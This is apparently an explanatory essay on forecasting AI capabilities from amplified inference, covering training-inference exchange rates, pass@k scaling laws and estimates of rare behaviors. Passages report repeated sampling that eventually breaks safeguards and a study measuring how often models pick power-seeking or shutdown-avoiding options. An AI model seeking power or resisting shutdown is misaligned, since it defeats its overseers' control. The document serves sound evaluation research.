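These numbers are probably too high. Researchers who invent a technique tend to publish the benchmarks where it does best, and Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they looked at newer models. The unit is also unreliable where extra training barely raises scores, because any technique that does raise them will seem equivalent to an enormous amount of training. For one combination of specialized training and majority voting, a straight-line fit gave a gain of 1,200,000 on the MATH benchmark, which Davidson and colleagues considered implausible.

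The inference multiples in these figures also depend on the baseline. In the table's AlphaCode example, the small model drew a million samples per problem and beat a larger model that was trained with about 100 times the compute but drew only a thousand. The small model used 1,000 times the inference it would have needed to draw a thousand samples itself. But it used only about 33 times as much inference as the larger model, which has about 31 times as many parameters and so needs about 31 times as much compute per sample.

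Both multiples are correct. The 33 matters to a company choosing between the two models, while an evaluator who multiplies a current model's usual inference budget needs the 1,000. Villalobos and Atkinson give an example with the same gap, in which a model matches one trained with ten times the compute by using 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference than the larger model, or 3 more than its own usual amount. In that example, an evaluator who multiplied a model's usual inference by 100 and assumed r was 1.5 would expect to preview 22 times the training compute, when the right answer is about five times.

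### Easy and hard questions

Averages over a benchmark hide a much bigger source of variation, the differences between its questions. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) compared a Google model, PaLM 2-S\*, with a version about 14 times larger on 500 competition problems from MATH. Both had the same amount of training data, so the larger model took about 14 times the training compute. The larger model gave one answer per question, while the smaller one could search among partial solutions with the help of a judge model or revise its answers several times.

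The researchers made the total compute equal on both sides, counting training and use together. How much the small model may then spend depends on how heavily people use it. Let R be the number of tokens the model produces over its working life divided by the number it was trained on, and let M be the ratio of model sizes. The small model's inference budget can then grow by a factor of

M + 3(M − 1)/R

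The first term is there because the larger model costs M times as much per token. The second is the training compute that the developer saved, spread over all the tokens the model will ever produce. With M at 14, the three values of R that they tested work out as follows:

| R | Inference multiple for the small model | r at which the two models tie |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 (light use) | about 258× | 2.1 |
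| 0.79 | about 63× | 1.6 |
| 22 (heavy use) | about 16× | 1.0 |

Snell and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by how often the small model got them right in 2,048 samples. On easy questions, the small model stayed ahead even under heavy use, which puts r at about 1 or below. On medium-difficulty questions, it was ahead when it had the larger budgets. On the hardest group, extra inference barely helped, and training was the better use of compute. For those questions, r is above 2, if it has any useful value.

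So the estimates for a single model on a single benchmark span the whole published range, and go beyond it on the hardest questions. This is awkward for forecasters, who are usually curious about the questions a model almost never gets right.

The experiment gave the small model some help. The researchers had trained it to revise its work, because they found that ordinary models of the time revised badly. They also used the answer key to sort the questions by difficulty and then picked the best method for each group, without counting the 2,048 samples used for sorting in the model's compute. They chose MATH as a test where models already have most of the knowledge they need, which makes it well suited to extra thinking.

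A follow-up, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025), reports that a model with one billion parameters can beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, the same set of 500 problems, if it uses its inference well. The best way to use it depended heavily on the model, the judge and the difficulty of the problem. The result shows what is possible with a well-chosen setup on a benchmark that suits the method. It doesn't give an exchange rate between training and inference, because it compares model sizes, not training compute.

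### What public test results suggest

These estimates all use old models. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla used more recent ones in the MIRI analysis, which he wrote as a fellow there in August 2026. He took scores and token counts from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs benchmarks on commercial models, and matched them with Epoch AI's estimates of each model's training compute. He grouped the models by training compute and by tokens used, and averaged the ten best scores in each group.

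His main finding is that a model trained with one order of magnitude less compute needs roughly 1.4 orders of magnitude more inference to perform equally well. This result comes from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. To score 70%, models trained with about 10^24 operations needed 1.6 million tokens for the whole test, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300.

The ratio of those two numbers is 14.4, which is 1.16 orders of magnitude rather than 1.4 (a factor of 25). Ruiloba Portilla cites these token counts in his appendix as the source of the 1.4, so it looks like an arithmetic slip, and 1.16 is the better reading of his data. 100 times the inference is worth 27 times the training at 1.4, but 53 times at 1.16. Both 1.4 and 1.16 fall within Villalobos and Atkinson's range.

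On four benchmarks, he also plotted scores against both training compute and tokens. The curves of equal capability are roughly L-shaped. In the bend of the L, a model with less training can reach the same score by using more tokens. On a test of reasoning over long documents, for instance, models trained with 10^23 to 10^24 operations needed about ten times as many tokens as models trained with 10^24 to 10^25. Along the arms of the L, extra tokens no longer make up for less training, nor does extra training reduce the number of tokens a model needs.

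Scores plateau in every half-year of releases that he examined, although newer models score higher for the same number of tokens and the token count at which scores peak has mostly grown. I would not read too much into the exact location of these peaks. Each point is a different model, so a mediocre model that uses many tokens makes the curve bend down at the far right even if no single model got worse by thinking longer. The data also leave out repeated sampling, which might keep raising scores after a single run levels off.

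The same problem affects the exchange rate, because nobody varied one model's training compute while holding everything else fixed. The models that reach 70% on little training compute may be newer ones with better data and methods, or may have learned from the outputs of larger models. If so, some of the apparent effect of tokens comes from better training, and an ordinary model with a tenth of the training compute would need more than 14 times the tokens. There is also an error in the other direction, because a smaller model uses less compute per token. Most of the training figures are outside estimates, too. The gap between 1.16 and 1.4 is therefore probably smaller than the error in either figure.

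OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b allow a fairer comparison. OpenAI released both on the same day and used about nine times as much compute to train the larger one. Users can set both to low, medium or high reasoning effort, and the larger model scored higher at every setting. Ruiloba Portilla then calculated how many points each model gained for the same proportional increase in tokens.

On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much as the smaller one, so the gap between them widens as both think longer, and the smaller model needs a steeply growing budget to keep up. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in simulated customer service, the smaller model gained more, so the gap narrows. Running gpt-oss-20b at high effort would therefore give a much more reliable preview of the larger model in customer service than in scientific programming.

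Each model's slope comes from only two settings, low and high, so we can't tell whether the lines bend or how much is noise. The ratio of 5.15 is best treated as a rough sign that the difference is large.

### One formula for training and attempts

All of these estimates treat r as a number to look up. It would be better to have a formula that predicts a score from training and inference together, and then to solve it for the exchange rate. Researchers at Apple have published one for repeated attempts. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters and measured pass@k on HumanEval, the set of short programming tasks. If Q is the pass rate, C the training compute and k the number of attempts, their law is

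log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + β log k + δ log C log k

A, α, β and δ are constants fitted to the data. −log Q measures how far the model falls short of solving every task. It is 0 when every task is solved (Q = 1) and grows without limit as Q falls towards zero. The law describes how this shortfall shrinks. For more training to help, α has to be negative.

Krajewski and colleagues fitted the constants to data from models trained with less than 6 × 10^21 operations and given at most 32 attempts, then tested the law on the rest of their data. The average error in the pass rate was 1.1 percentage points on the fitted data and 2.8 points on the held-out data, or 6.3% and 7.9% in relative terms.

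They did not work out what the law implies for the exchange rate, but it takes only a few lines. A model trained with compute C that makes k attempts has

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C + (β + δ log C) log k

A better-trained model with compute C′ that makes a single attempt has log k = 0, so the last two terms of the law vanish:

log(−log Q) = log A + α log C′

If the two models have the same pass rate, the right-hand sides are equal. Taking log A from both and rearranging gives

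C′/C = k^((β + δ log C)/α)

This is the training multiple that k attempts are worth. The exponent plays the part of 1/r in the simpler formula, so the exchange rate is

r = α/(β + δ log C)

The exponent r depends on C unless δ is zero. Krajewski and colleagues found that the pass rate improves faster with more attempts when a model has had more training, which means that δ is negative. Since α is also negative, r grows with C, so the same number of attempts is worth a larger multiple of training for a strong model than for a weak one.

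As a hypothetical example, suppose the exponent is 0.5 for a model trained with 10^21 operations, so that 100 attempts are worth ten times the training. Suppose also that each further factor of ten in training adds 0.1 to the exponent. Then 100 attempts are worth 16 times the training at 10^22 operations and 25 times at 10^23. An evaluator who measured r on small models and applied it to a large one would underestimate how much extra training the large model's amplified score corresponds to.

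That result would be useful if it holds for today's models, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does. The law describes models straight after their initial training, before the reinforcement learning that now teaches them to reason at length. It covers only separate attempts with a checker, not one long run. The largest models held back for testing had only 6.7 times the training compute of the largest models used in the fit, so a multiple of 27 or 100 goes well beyond the evidence. Small errors in the score also become large errors in the multiple. If ten times the training adds ten points, an error of 2.8 points changes the multiple by a factor of about 1.9.

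The law also predicts that the pass rate will always approach 100% with enough attempts, but some of the models in the last section solved nothing in 10,000 attempts.

### Why the rate is local

The plateaus, the hard questions and the L-shaped curves all have the same explanation. At any point on the graph, the exchange rate is a ratio of two slopes:

r = (points gained from ten times the training) / (points gained from ten times the inference)

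If ten times the training adds 14 points and ten times the inference adds 10, then r is 1.4. But as inference grows, scores tend to stay flat while the model has almost no chance of success, then climb, then flatten out again. On the flat parts, the gain from inference, which is the denominator of r, is close to zero. If ten times the inference adds only two points while ten times the training still adds 14, r rises to 7. Villalobos and Atkinson stopped counting a trade as efficient when the rate got worse than 6 to 1.

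An exchange rate therefore holds only between the point where a model starts to succeed and the point where its score levels off. Epoch AI's *Train once deploy many AI and increasing returns* says the trade works within a limited span, often a few orders of magnitude. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that spending on inference can be more efficient than spending on training, but only for tasks that models can solve with more inference.

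This matters a lot for long extrapolations. Ord has worried that enough inference could make a model trained with 10^24 operations perform like one trained with 10^27. In theory, that would take about 3,000 times the inference at a rate of 1.16, about 16,000 times at 1.4, and a million times at 2. Ruiloba Portilla thinks the plateaus make such a jump less likely, because a model may level off long before its inference budget grows that much. If it does, exchange rates measured at smaller budgets can't be used to predict its performance beyond that point.

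A benchmark's average score can also be misleading when few of its tasks are in the useful range. Some tasks may have levelled off and others may not have started to improve, while a handful in between produce all the gains. Evaluators can check for this by plotting groups of tasks separately, as Snell and colleagues did. They can also check whether the last tenfold increase in budget added much less than the one before. If it did, the published rates probably no longer apply.

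### From an exchange rate to a date

Within the useful range, a forecaster can turn the training multiple into a rough date by assuming a growth rate for training compute. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used for the initial training of language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. The table uses that rate to show the time until developers train a model that matches the present one amplified 100 times. Growth may have slowed since 2024, so the table also shows the time at threefold growth a year, a rate assumed for comparison.

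| r | Worth in training | Wait at 5× a year | Wait at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100× | 2.9 years | 4.2 years |
| 1.16 | 53× | 2.5 years | 3.6 years |
| 1.4 | 27× | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 2 | 10× | 1.4 years | 2.1 years |

Assuming a lower r makes the amplified model appear to be further ahead, so evaluators expect more time to prepare. An evaluator who assumes a rate of 1 when the true rate is 2 will expect the matching model in almost three years, but it will arrive in less than a year and a half. Assuming the higher rate is therefore more cautious for safety planning.

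Even these waits are probably too long, because they count only the growth in compute, and developers also find better ways to use it. If better methods tripled the effectiveness of training compute every year, on top of fivefold annual growth in compute itself, the wait would fall to 1.7 years at a rate of 1 and to about ten months at a rate of 2. Falling prices could make the original expensive run affordable even sooner, without any new model.

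The ten months also count from when the developer trained the present model, not from when the evaluator tested it. If the evaluator tested it six months after training, four months would remain.

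## Can cheap runs predict larger budgets and larger models?

An evaluator must pay for the amplified runs before applying an exchange rate to the amplified score. If each attempt costs several dollars, ten thousand attempts at every task soon become unaffordable. It would be much cheaper to make a few attempts at each task and forecast the result of making thousands. Developers similarly want to use tests on small models to forecast how a large one will perform before they pay to train it.

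Forecasts for larger budgets and forecasts for larger models both depend on success rates too small to show up in an ordinary test. A task that a model solves once in 1,000 attempts adds almost nothing to its pass@1 but a lot to its pass@1,000. A larger model may solve the same task routinely.

### Success rates that look like zero

On some tasks, language models score close to zero until they reach a certain size, then improve quickly. These jumps, which researchers call emergent abilities, make forecasting difficult. But a score of zero may only mean that the test was too short to detect a success rate of, say, one in 10,000.

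*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) introduced PassUntil, a method for measuring such rates. The model attempts a task until it has passed r times. If that takes K attempts, the estimated success rate is r/K. Hu and colleagues set r to 1 or 2 and capped attempts at around 100,000.

The estimate tends to be too high when r is this small, because an early lucky success raises it a lot. If the true rate is one in 10,000, the estimates average about nine in 10,000 when r is 1 and about two in 10,000 when r is 2. Averaging over many tasks doesn't remove this bias, but measuring small and large models in the same way makes it less harmful to a forecast.

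To forecast a larger model, Hu and colleagues also needed to know what shape the improvement should take. A language model's loss on a token measures how unlikely the model considered the correct token, so the probability of that token is exp(−loss). As models grow, the loss tends to fall as a power of the number of parameters, N. To give the right answer, the model has to produce every token in it. Multiplying the probabilities means adding the losses, so the success rate P is

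P = exp(−c N^(−α))

where c and α are constants for the task. Taking logarithms twice gives a straight line:

log(−log P) = log c − α log N

This assumes that one way of writing the answer dominates, and that the losses on all its tokens shrink towards zero at the same rate.

If α is about 0.3, each tenfold increase in size halves −log P, which is the same as taking the square root of P. If a model succeeds 0.01% of the time, the next four models, each ten times larger than the last, would succeed 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% of the time. An evaluator who made 100 attempts with each model would see no successes from the first, perhaps one from the second, and then a sudden rise. The same five models lie on a straight line when log(−log P) is plotted against the log of model size.

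Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on code and one on a mix of code and general text. They used the models with up to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of the largest one. In one method, they fitted a single line to the average success rate. In a more detailed method, they fitted a curve to each question and averaged the results. For questions the small models solved too rarely, they used those models' loss on the correct answer instead.

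| Task and training data | Actual success rate | Forecast from a single line | Forecast from a curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% (9% too high) | 5.987% (0.05% too low) |
| HumanEval, mixture | 4.279% | 5.191% (21% too high) | 4.402% (3% too high) |
| Date Understanding, mixture | 0.346% | 0.377% (9% too high) | 0.352% (2% too high) |
| Emoji Movie, mixture | 0.261% | 0.238% (9% too low) | 0.311% (19% too high) |

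In Date Understanding, models answer questions about dates, and in Emoji Movie they name the film that a row of emojis represents. The 0.05% error is the best known of these results, but it is also the lowest of four, and the simpler method did better on Emoji Movie. An error of 19% would still be good enough for most purposes, since the small models would probably have scored zero on an ordinary test.

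The forecasts also extrapolated only a short way. The largest model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest. Because Hu and colleagues increased the training data in proportion, the largest model took about 2.6 times the training compute. At the fivefold annual growth used in the last section, that is about seven months of growth.

Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model has to pick up an unnatural pattern from a few examples. On five of them, success rates rose increasingly faster than the straight line, so a forecast from small models would have been too low. For safety work, that is more dangerous than a forecast that is too high. On the other three, the smallest models never passed, even with 100,000 attempts, which left too few data points to judge the shape of the trend.

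Researchers have often suggested that emergent abilities come from tasks with many reasoning steps. Hu and colleagues show that if each step follows the straight line, the curve for the whole task should bend the other way, because the slowest-improving step eventually limits overall performance. They suggest that a model may contain several mechanisms for the same task, and that one that starts worse but improves faster takes over in larger models. A curve based on two such mechanisms fits their data better than the straight line. However, they chose that curve after seeing the data, and they call their check superficial.

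### How small can the test models be?

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tests much longer extrapolations. It uses Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including copies saved partway through training, which together span about five orders of magnitude of training compute. The models made repeated attempts at 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH.

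The researchers set aside the most expensive model as the target. They fitted a formula to the models below some compute limit, used it to forecast the target, and then raised the limit step by step to see when the forecasts became reliable. They did this for three formulas. The simplest uses only training compute C:

−log(pass@k) = E + A / C^α

E is the shortfall that would remain with unlimited training. Krajewski and colleagues use a single law to cover both training and attempts, but here E, A and α have separate values for each number of attempts, k. On GSM8K, E falls from about 2 with one attempt to nearly zero with 100, and α rises from about 0.12 with one attempt to 0.38 with 10,000. The pass rate therefore improves faster with training when the model has more attempts.

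On GSM8K, this formula gave useful forecasts of pass@1 and pass@100 once the fit included models trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's compute. The error then settled at about 10% of −log(pass@k), so the forecast for a model that actually solves 10% of problems would be roughly 8% or 13%. Useful forecasts of pass@10,000 required models trained with about a thirtieth of the target's compute.

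Another formula has separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. It fitted the existing models more closely but was no better overall at forecasting the target.

The third formula replaces compute with the probability that a model assigns to the benchmark's own written solutions. On GSM8K, fitting it only to models that used about 100,000 times less compute than the target gave constants close to their final values. Schaeffer and colleagues consider this promising for long-range forecasts. But on MATH, the main constant was stable only over a compute range of about a factor of 100, and they don't know why.

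Predicting the target's pass rate with this formula requires both stable constants and the probability that the target assigns to the written solutions. Measuring that probability takes little compute once the model exists, because the model only has to read each solution. Before training, it has to be forecast too. The formula is therefore better suited to estimating an existing model's pass@10,000 without making 10,000 attempts than to predicting the pass rate of a model that hasn't been trained. Even with all the data available, the three formulas were about equally accurate.

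A bigger problem is that all the models came from one family, Pythia, with one training recipe. On MATH, the fitted value of E for 10,000 attempts is about 0.45, which implies that no amount of training would raise pass@10,000 above about 64%. This ceiling seems to reflect Pythia and its training data more than the benchmark, since the smaller Llama 3 model in the repeated-attempts experiment reached 98.44% on MATH with the same number of attempts. Schaeffer and colleagues instead interpret the ceiling as a measure of how hard the benchmark is. The formulas are somewhat useful to a developer who scales up a fixed recipe, but much less useful to an outside evaluator who wants to anticipate another company's next model.

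### Training on the task instead of sampling

Sampling can't help if a small model never succeeds. PassUntil also fails on multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives a small model a respectable score and hides its progress. To expose an ability early, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, instead fine-tuned small models, training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models start to beat chance at a smaller size than ordinary models do.

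Snell and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning examples, recorded how this moved the point at which improvement began, and fitted a curve to predict where it would begin for models without this fine-tuning. They needed the curve because the later model may not be fine-tuned, so the fine-tuned score can't itself serve as the forecast. They tested the method on four benchmarks where large models had already passed that point: GSM8K, a language test called CoLA, and two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and CommonsenseQA. In some cases, they could accurately predict whether models with up to four times the training compute would do better than chance.

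| Forecasting method | What it needs | Distance covered, in training compute | Equivalent time at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | a checker, and at least rare successes | about 2.6× | about 7 months |
| Fine-tuning | training examples for the task | up to 4×, in some cases | about 10 months |
| Pythia compute formula | many models from one recipe | about 100× | about 2.9 years |

The distances aren't directly comparable. Fine-tuning starts from models that do no better than chance, the hardest starting point, and predicts only whether an ability has appeared. The Pythia formula predicts a score, but for a model that was trained with the same recipe as every model used to fit the formula.

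### Why the average improves more slowly than any one task

Forecasting how one model will do with a larger budget looks easier, because the model stays the same. For a single task with success rate p, the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. But when researchers average over a whole benchmark, they often find that the failure rate falls much more slowly, as a power of k. To see why, suppose a benchmark has three tasks, which a model solves in 10%, 1% and 0.1% of attempts.

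| Attempts | Failure on the 10% task | On the 1% task | On the 0.1% task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 75% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 37% | 90% | 42% |
| 1,000 | about 0 | under 0.01% | 37% | 12% |
| 10,000 | about 0 | about 0 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% |

The failure rate on each task drops sharply once the number of attempts is well above 1/p, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Up to 1,000 attempts, the benchmark always has harder tasks that are still often unsolved, so the average failure rate declines gradually. Beyond 1,000 attempts, no harder tasks remain, and the average drops sharply too.

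Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out exactly which mixture of tasks produces a power law. Let f(p) describe how many tasks have each success rate p. Average failure after k attempts is

F(k) = ∫ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

When k is large, only tasks with p near zero still contribute, so only the shape of f near zero matters. Suppose it is close to c p^(b−1) there. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−kp), and substituting u = kp gives

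F(k) ≈ c ∫ e^(−kp) p^(b−1) dp = c k^(−b) ∫ e^(−u) u^(b−1) du

The last integral doesn't depend on k, so average failure falls as k^(−b). The tasks still unsolved after k attempts are mostly those with success rates below about 1/k, and the share of such tasks shrinks as k^(−b). Making ten times as many attempts cuts average failure to a tenth if b is 1, but only to about half if b is 0.3. Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if average failure follows a power law at large k, the distribution of success rates must have this shape near zero.

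They tested the explanation on data from Pythia models attempting 128 MATH problems and from commercial models answering 159 prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In both sets, the failure rate on each item fell exponentially with more attempts, while most of the average failure rates followed power laws. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which eventually gave a harmful answer to every prompt. Its prompts did not include a range of increasingly difficult ones, so its average failure rate fell faster than any power law, as in the last row of the table.

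### Forecasting from the spread of difficulty

Plotting pass@k for the attempts already made and extending the line is a poor way to forecast it, according to Kazdan and colleagues. The points on the line all come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. A power law may also hold only at values of k well beyond the data, if it holds at all. In their tests, extended lines often gave impossible pass rates above 100%.

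The spread of success rates determines the whole pass@k curve, so an evaluator can estimate that spread and calculate pass@k from it. Schaeffer and colleagues had already proposed a version of this method, which estimated the exponent b on synthetic data with about a tenth of the error of line-fitting. Kazdan and colleagues, several of whom worked on that method, found that the way it grouped tasks into bins gave too much weight to very hard tasks, and that it consistently underestimated pass@k at large k.

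Their replacement assumes that success rates across tasks follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. If a task gets n attempts, the chance of exactly s successes is then

Pr(s) = C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function available in any statistics package. This is the beta-binomial distribution. The evaluator counts the successes on each task, finds the α and β that make those counts most likely, and calculates

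pass@k = 1 − B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

For example, if α is 0.5 and β is 1, the model solves 33% of tasks in one attempt. Its average failure rate is about 9% after 100 attempts and 0.9% after 10,000. At large k, the failure rate falls as k^(−α), so α corresponds to b in the power law.

A forecast of pass@1,000 is hardly affected by whether a model solves a task on 25% or 75% of attempts, because it is practically certain to succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts either way. But if its success rate per attempt is 0.1%, it has a 63% chance of solving the task within 1,000 attempts, compared with 1% if the rate is 0.001%. Kazdan and colleagues therefore also change how attempts are allocated, giving each new one to the task with the fewest successes so far. If several tasks are tied, they choose the one with the fewest attempts.

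They tested the forecasts on published data with 10,000 attempts per item, covering competition mathematics, competitive programming and prompts that test safeguards. In one comparison, the forecasts used 10,000 attempts for a whole benchmark, which is fewer than 80 per item for a set of 128. Their method came closest to the true curves across models and datasets, and for some models its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the alternatives'.

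An experiment on synthetic data suggests that most of the improvement comes from the beta-binomial fit rather than from giving hard tasks extra attempts. The experiment used 64 tasks, with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a total of 256 attempts to forecast pass@1,000. When every task got equal attempts, the typical error was about 17 percentage points for the older binned method and about 0.4 points for the beta-binomial fit. When hard tasks got extra attempts, the errors were about 5 points and 0.2 points. The test favored the beta-binomial fit, because an even spread is itself a beta distribution. On the real datasets, Kazdan and colleagues found it difficult to isolate any benefit from the extra attempts on hard tasks.

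They also note that AI companies would need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more than 10,000 attempts. They had no data at that scale to check their forecasts against.

### What more tasks can't fix

The main objection to all such forecasts is that the data may be insufficient to make them. Singh and Singh prove that n attempts per task do not, in general, determine pass@k for any k above n, even with unlimited tasks.

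Two models can perform identically with two attempts per task and very differently with 100. Suppose model A never solves a quarter of the tasks, solves half of them 50% of the time, and always solves the remaining quarter. Model B solves half the tasks about 14.6% of the time and the other half about 85.4% of the time. With two attempts per task, both models get no successes on 37.5% of tasks, one success on 25%, and two on 37.5%. Even testing a million more tasks at two attempts each would not distinguish the models. But with 100 attempts per task, model A solves 75% of tasks and model B solves nearly all of them.

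A third attempt per task would help distinguish these two models only if their averages of p³ differed. Those averages are equal here because both spreads are symmetric around 50%.

 It takes a fourth attempt to tell them apart.

The general proof follows the same reasoning. Counts from n attempts per task determine the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n across tasks, and nothing more about the spread. Average failure after k attempts is the average of (1 − p)^k, which involves powers up to p^k. Adding tasks makes the known averages more precise, but only more attempts per task can provide the averages of higher powers. For some exceptional spreads, the first n averages determine the whole spread.

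Singh and Singh measured how much this matters using the published Llama 3 data, which has 10,000 attempts per task. They calculated the range of failure rates after 1,000 attempts that an evaluator could not rule out with only 16 attempts per task, even with unlimited tasks. The highest rate in that range was from 1.5 to over 2,600 times the lowest, depending on the model and benchmark. The table converts their results into pass rates.

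| Benchmark and model | pass@1,000 in the full data | Possible range from 16 attempts per task | Highest failure rate ÷ lowest | Possible range from 64 attempts per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Llama 3 8B | 93.3% | 83.2% to 99.9% | 183 | 93.2% to 93.4% |
| MATH, Llama 3 70B | 96.9% | 92.5% to nearly 100% | 2,612 | 96.8% to 96.9% |
| GSM8K, Llama 3 70B | 99.8% | 99.5% to 99.8% | 2.2 | 99.8% |
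| CodeContests, Llama 3 70B | 28.7% | 22.5% to 49.7% | 1.5 | 28.7% |

The factor of 2,612 corresponds to a gap of less than eight percentage points in the pass rate, while the factor of 1.5 corresponds to a gap of 27 points. CodeContests is therefore the bigger concern for someone estimating how many programming problems a model could solve. But for someone estimating how often a safeguard holds through 1,000 attempts, the failure rate itself matters, and a factor of 2,612 would make the forecast useless.

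With 64 attempts per task, the ranges narrow almost to single values in all four cases, so the objection is much less serious for an evaluator who can afford that many. At the $10 a run that AISI reported for hacking tasks, 16 attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost about $11,000, and 64 would cost about $45,000. But these ranges assume unlimited tasks, and real benchmarks have perhaps a hundred. Singh and Singh also give a cruder calculation that allows for a limited number of tasks and makes no assumption about the spread. For the smaller Llama model on MATH with 16 attempts per task, it typically gives a range for pass@1,000 as wide as 58% to 100%.

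With 64 attempts per task, the beta-binomial forecast overstated failure after 1,000 attempts by between 6% and 43% on three of the four datasets. On GSM8K, it understated failure by a factor of more than 85. The model solved one of the 127 problems in only 13 of 10,000 attempts, and each of the others more than 20% of the time. A smooth curve fitted to so many easy problems gives almost no weight to such an outlier. The forecast of pass@1,000 was wrong by only about 0.2 percentage points, so this error too matters mainly to people who study rare failures.

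Singh and Singh argue that a forecast of this kind gets part of its answer from the assumed curve, so the evidence for it has to come from its record of correct predictions. They say they don't reject such forecasts, but they want evaluators to report direct measurements, the range that the data allow, and the fitted-curve forecast separately. Giving hard tasks extra attempts collects more of the missing information, but doesn't by itself avoid relying on the assumed curve.

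### Rare behavior in wide use

A widely used model effectively makes an enormous number of attempts, even when no one is trying to amplify it. A developer may test a few thousand queries before release, while users send billions a day, so a harmful response too rare to appear in the test can appear in use.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this risk from small tests. Instead of recording whether a query produced the behavior once, they estimate the probability that it would. They then ask how high that probability is for the riskiest query in a set of n, and how it grows with n. If Q(n) is that highest probability, their method assumes a straight line on the same double logarithm that Hu and colleagues used:

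−log(−log Q(n)) = s + t log n

They fit the constants s and t to the ten riskiest queries in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of queries. For example, if the riskiest of 100 queries has a 0.01% chance of producing the behavior and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance, the line gives a 10% chance for the riskiest of 10,000 and 32% for the riskiest of 100,000. The theory behind the line describes the extremes of large samples, so they leave the other queries out of the fit, and thousands of harmless ones can't distort it. But a forecast based on ten queries depends heavily on which ones happened to be in the test.

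Jones and colleagues compared this with a simpler forecast that fits a bell curve to all the queries. In tests on requests for harmful information, they used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000:

- The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast 90,000, this rose to 86%.
- The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the bell curve. Some of the misses must therefore have been very large.
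- The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

They also forecast the chance of at least one harmful response across the whole set, with one response per query. With 1,000 test queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the bell curve. This chance could be high even when no single query was likely to produce a harmful response, because many small risks add up.

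The method did better on a less extreme problem. Jones and colleagues gave a model many different sets of standing instructions and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was undesirable, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The method's forecasts of the highest probability that any instructions would give that option were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the bell curve. Developers most need a forecast when no instructions in the test have made the undesirable answer the more likely one. In those cases, the error was 14 points, compared with 18 for the bell curve.

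A forecast that is off by a factor of 20 or 50 would be far too inaccurate for predicting a benchmark score, but it can still be useful for a safety decision. If a behavior never appears in testing but is forecast to probably appear within 10,000 queries, a developer who expects billions of queries has good reason to fix the problem before release, even if the true figure is 500,000.

The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test, and the later queries always came from the same source as the test queries. In real deployments, people find new uses for a model, and those who want to misuse it change their approach when the first one fails. A developer can partly correct for this by drawing test queries from recent use and updating the forecast after release, but a test made before release can't include requests that nobody has thought of yet.

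## How does an expensive success become a cheap one, and how fast?

An expensive result can become cheap through training or through efficiency. A developer can train a new model to do in one attempt what took the old model many, or efficiency gains can make the same work cost less. The two overlap, because training a smaller model to produce a result is one way to cut its cost, but they have different limits.

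### Training on the successes

Take the model from the first section that solves a programming task in 2% of single attempts. Suppose its developer has 1,000 tasks of that difficulty, each with a unit test. The developer can turn expensive successes into training data like this:

1. The model makes 100 attempts at each task.
2. The tests pick out the programs that work, about 2,000 of them, spread over about 870 of the tasks.
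3. The developer trains the model to write those programs when it sees those tasks.
4. The new model succeeds more often, including on similar tasks if the training generalizes, and the process starts again.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2022 method called STaR as a forerunner of today's reasoning models. In STaR, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, and the developer trains it further on the reasoning that reached the right answer.

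Distillation can turn an expensive success into a cheap one. The teacher is the model running with expensive inference, and the student can be the same model or a smaller one. If the teacher is a different, stronger model, the student can also learn things that its own attempts would never have produced.

Reinforcement learning does without the separate data set. In a common method for language models, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem and a checker gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. The software then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

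advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4.

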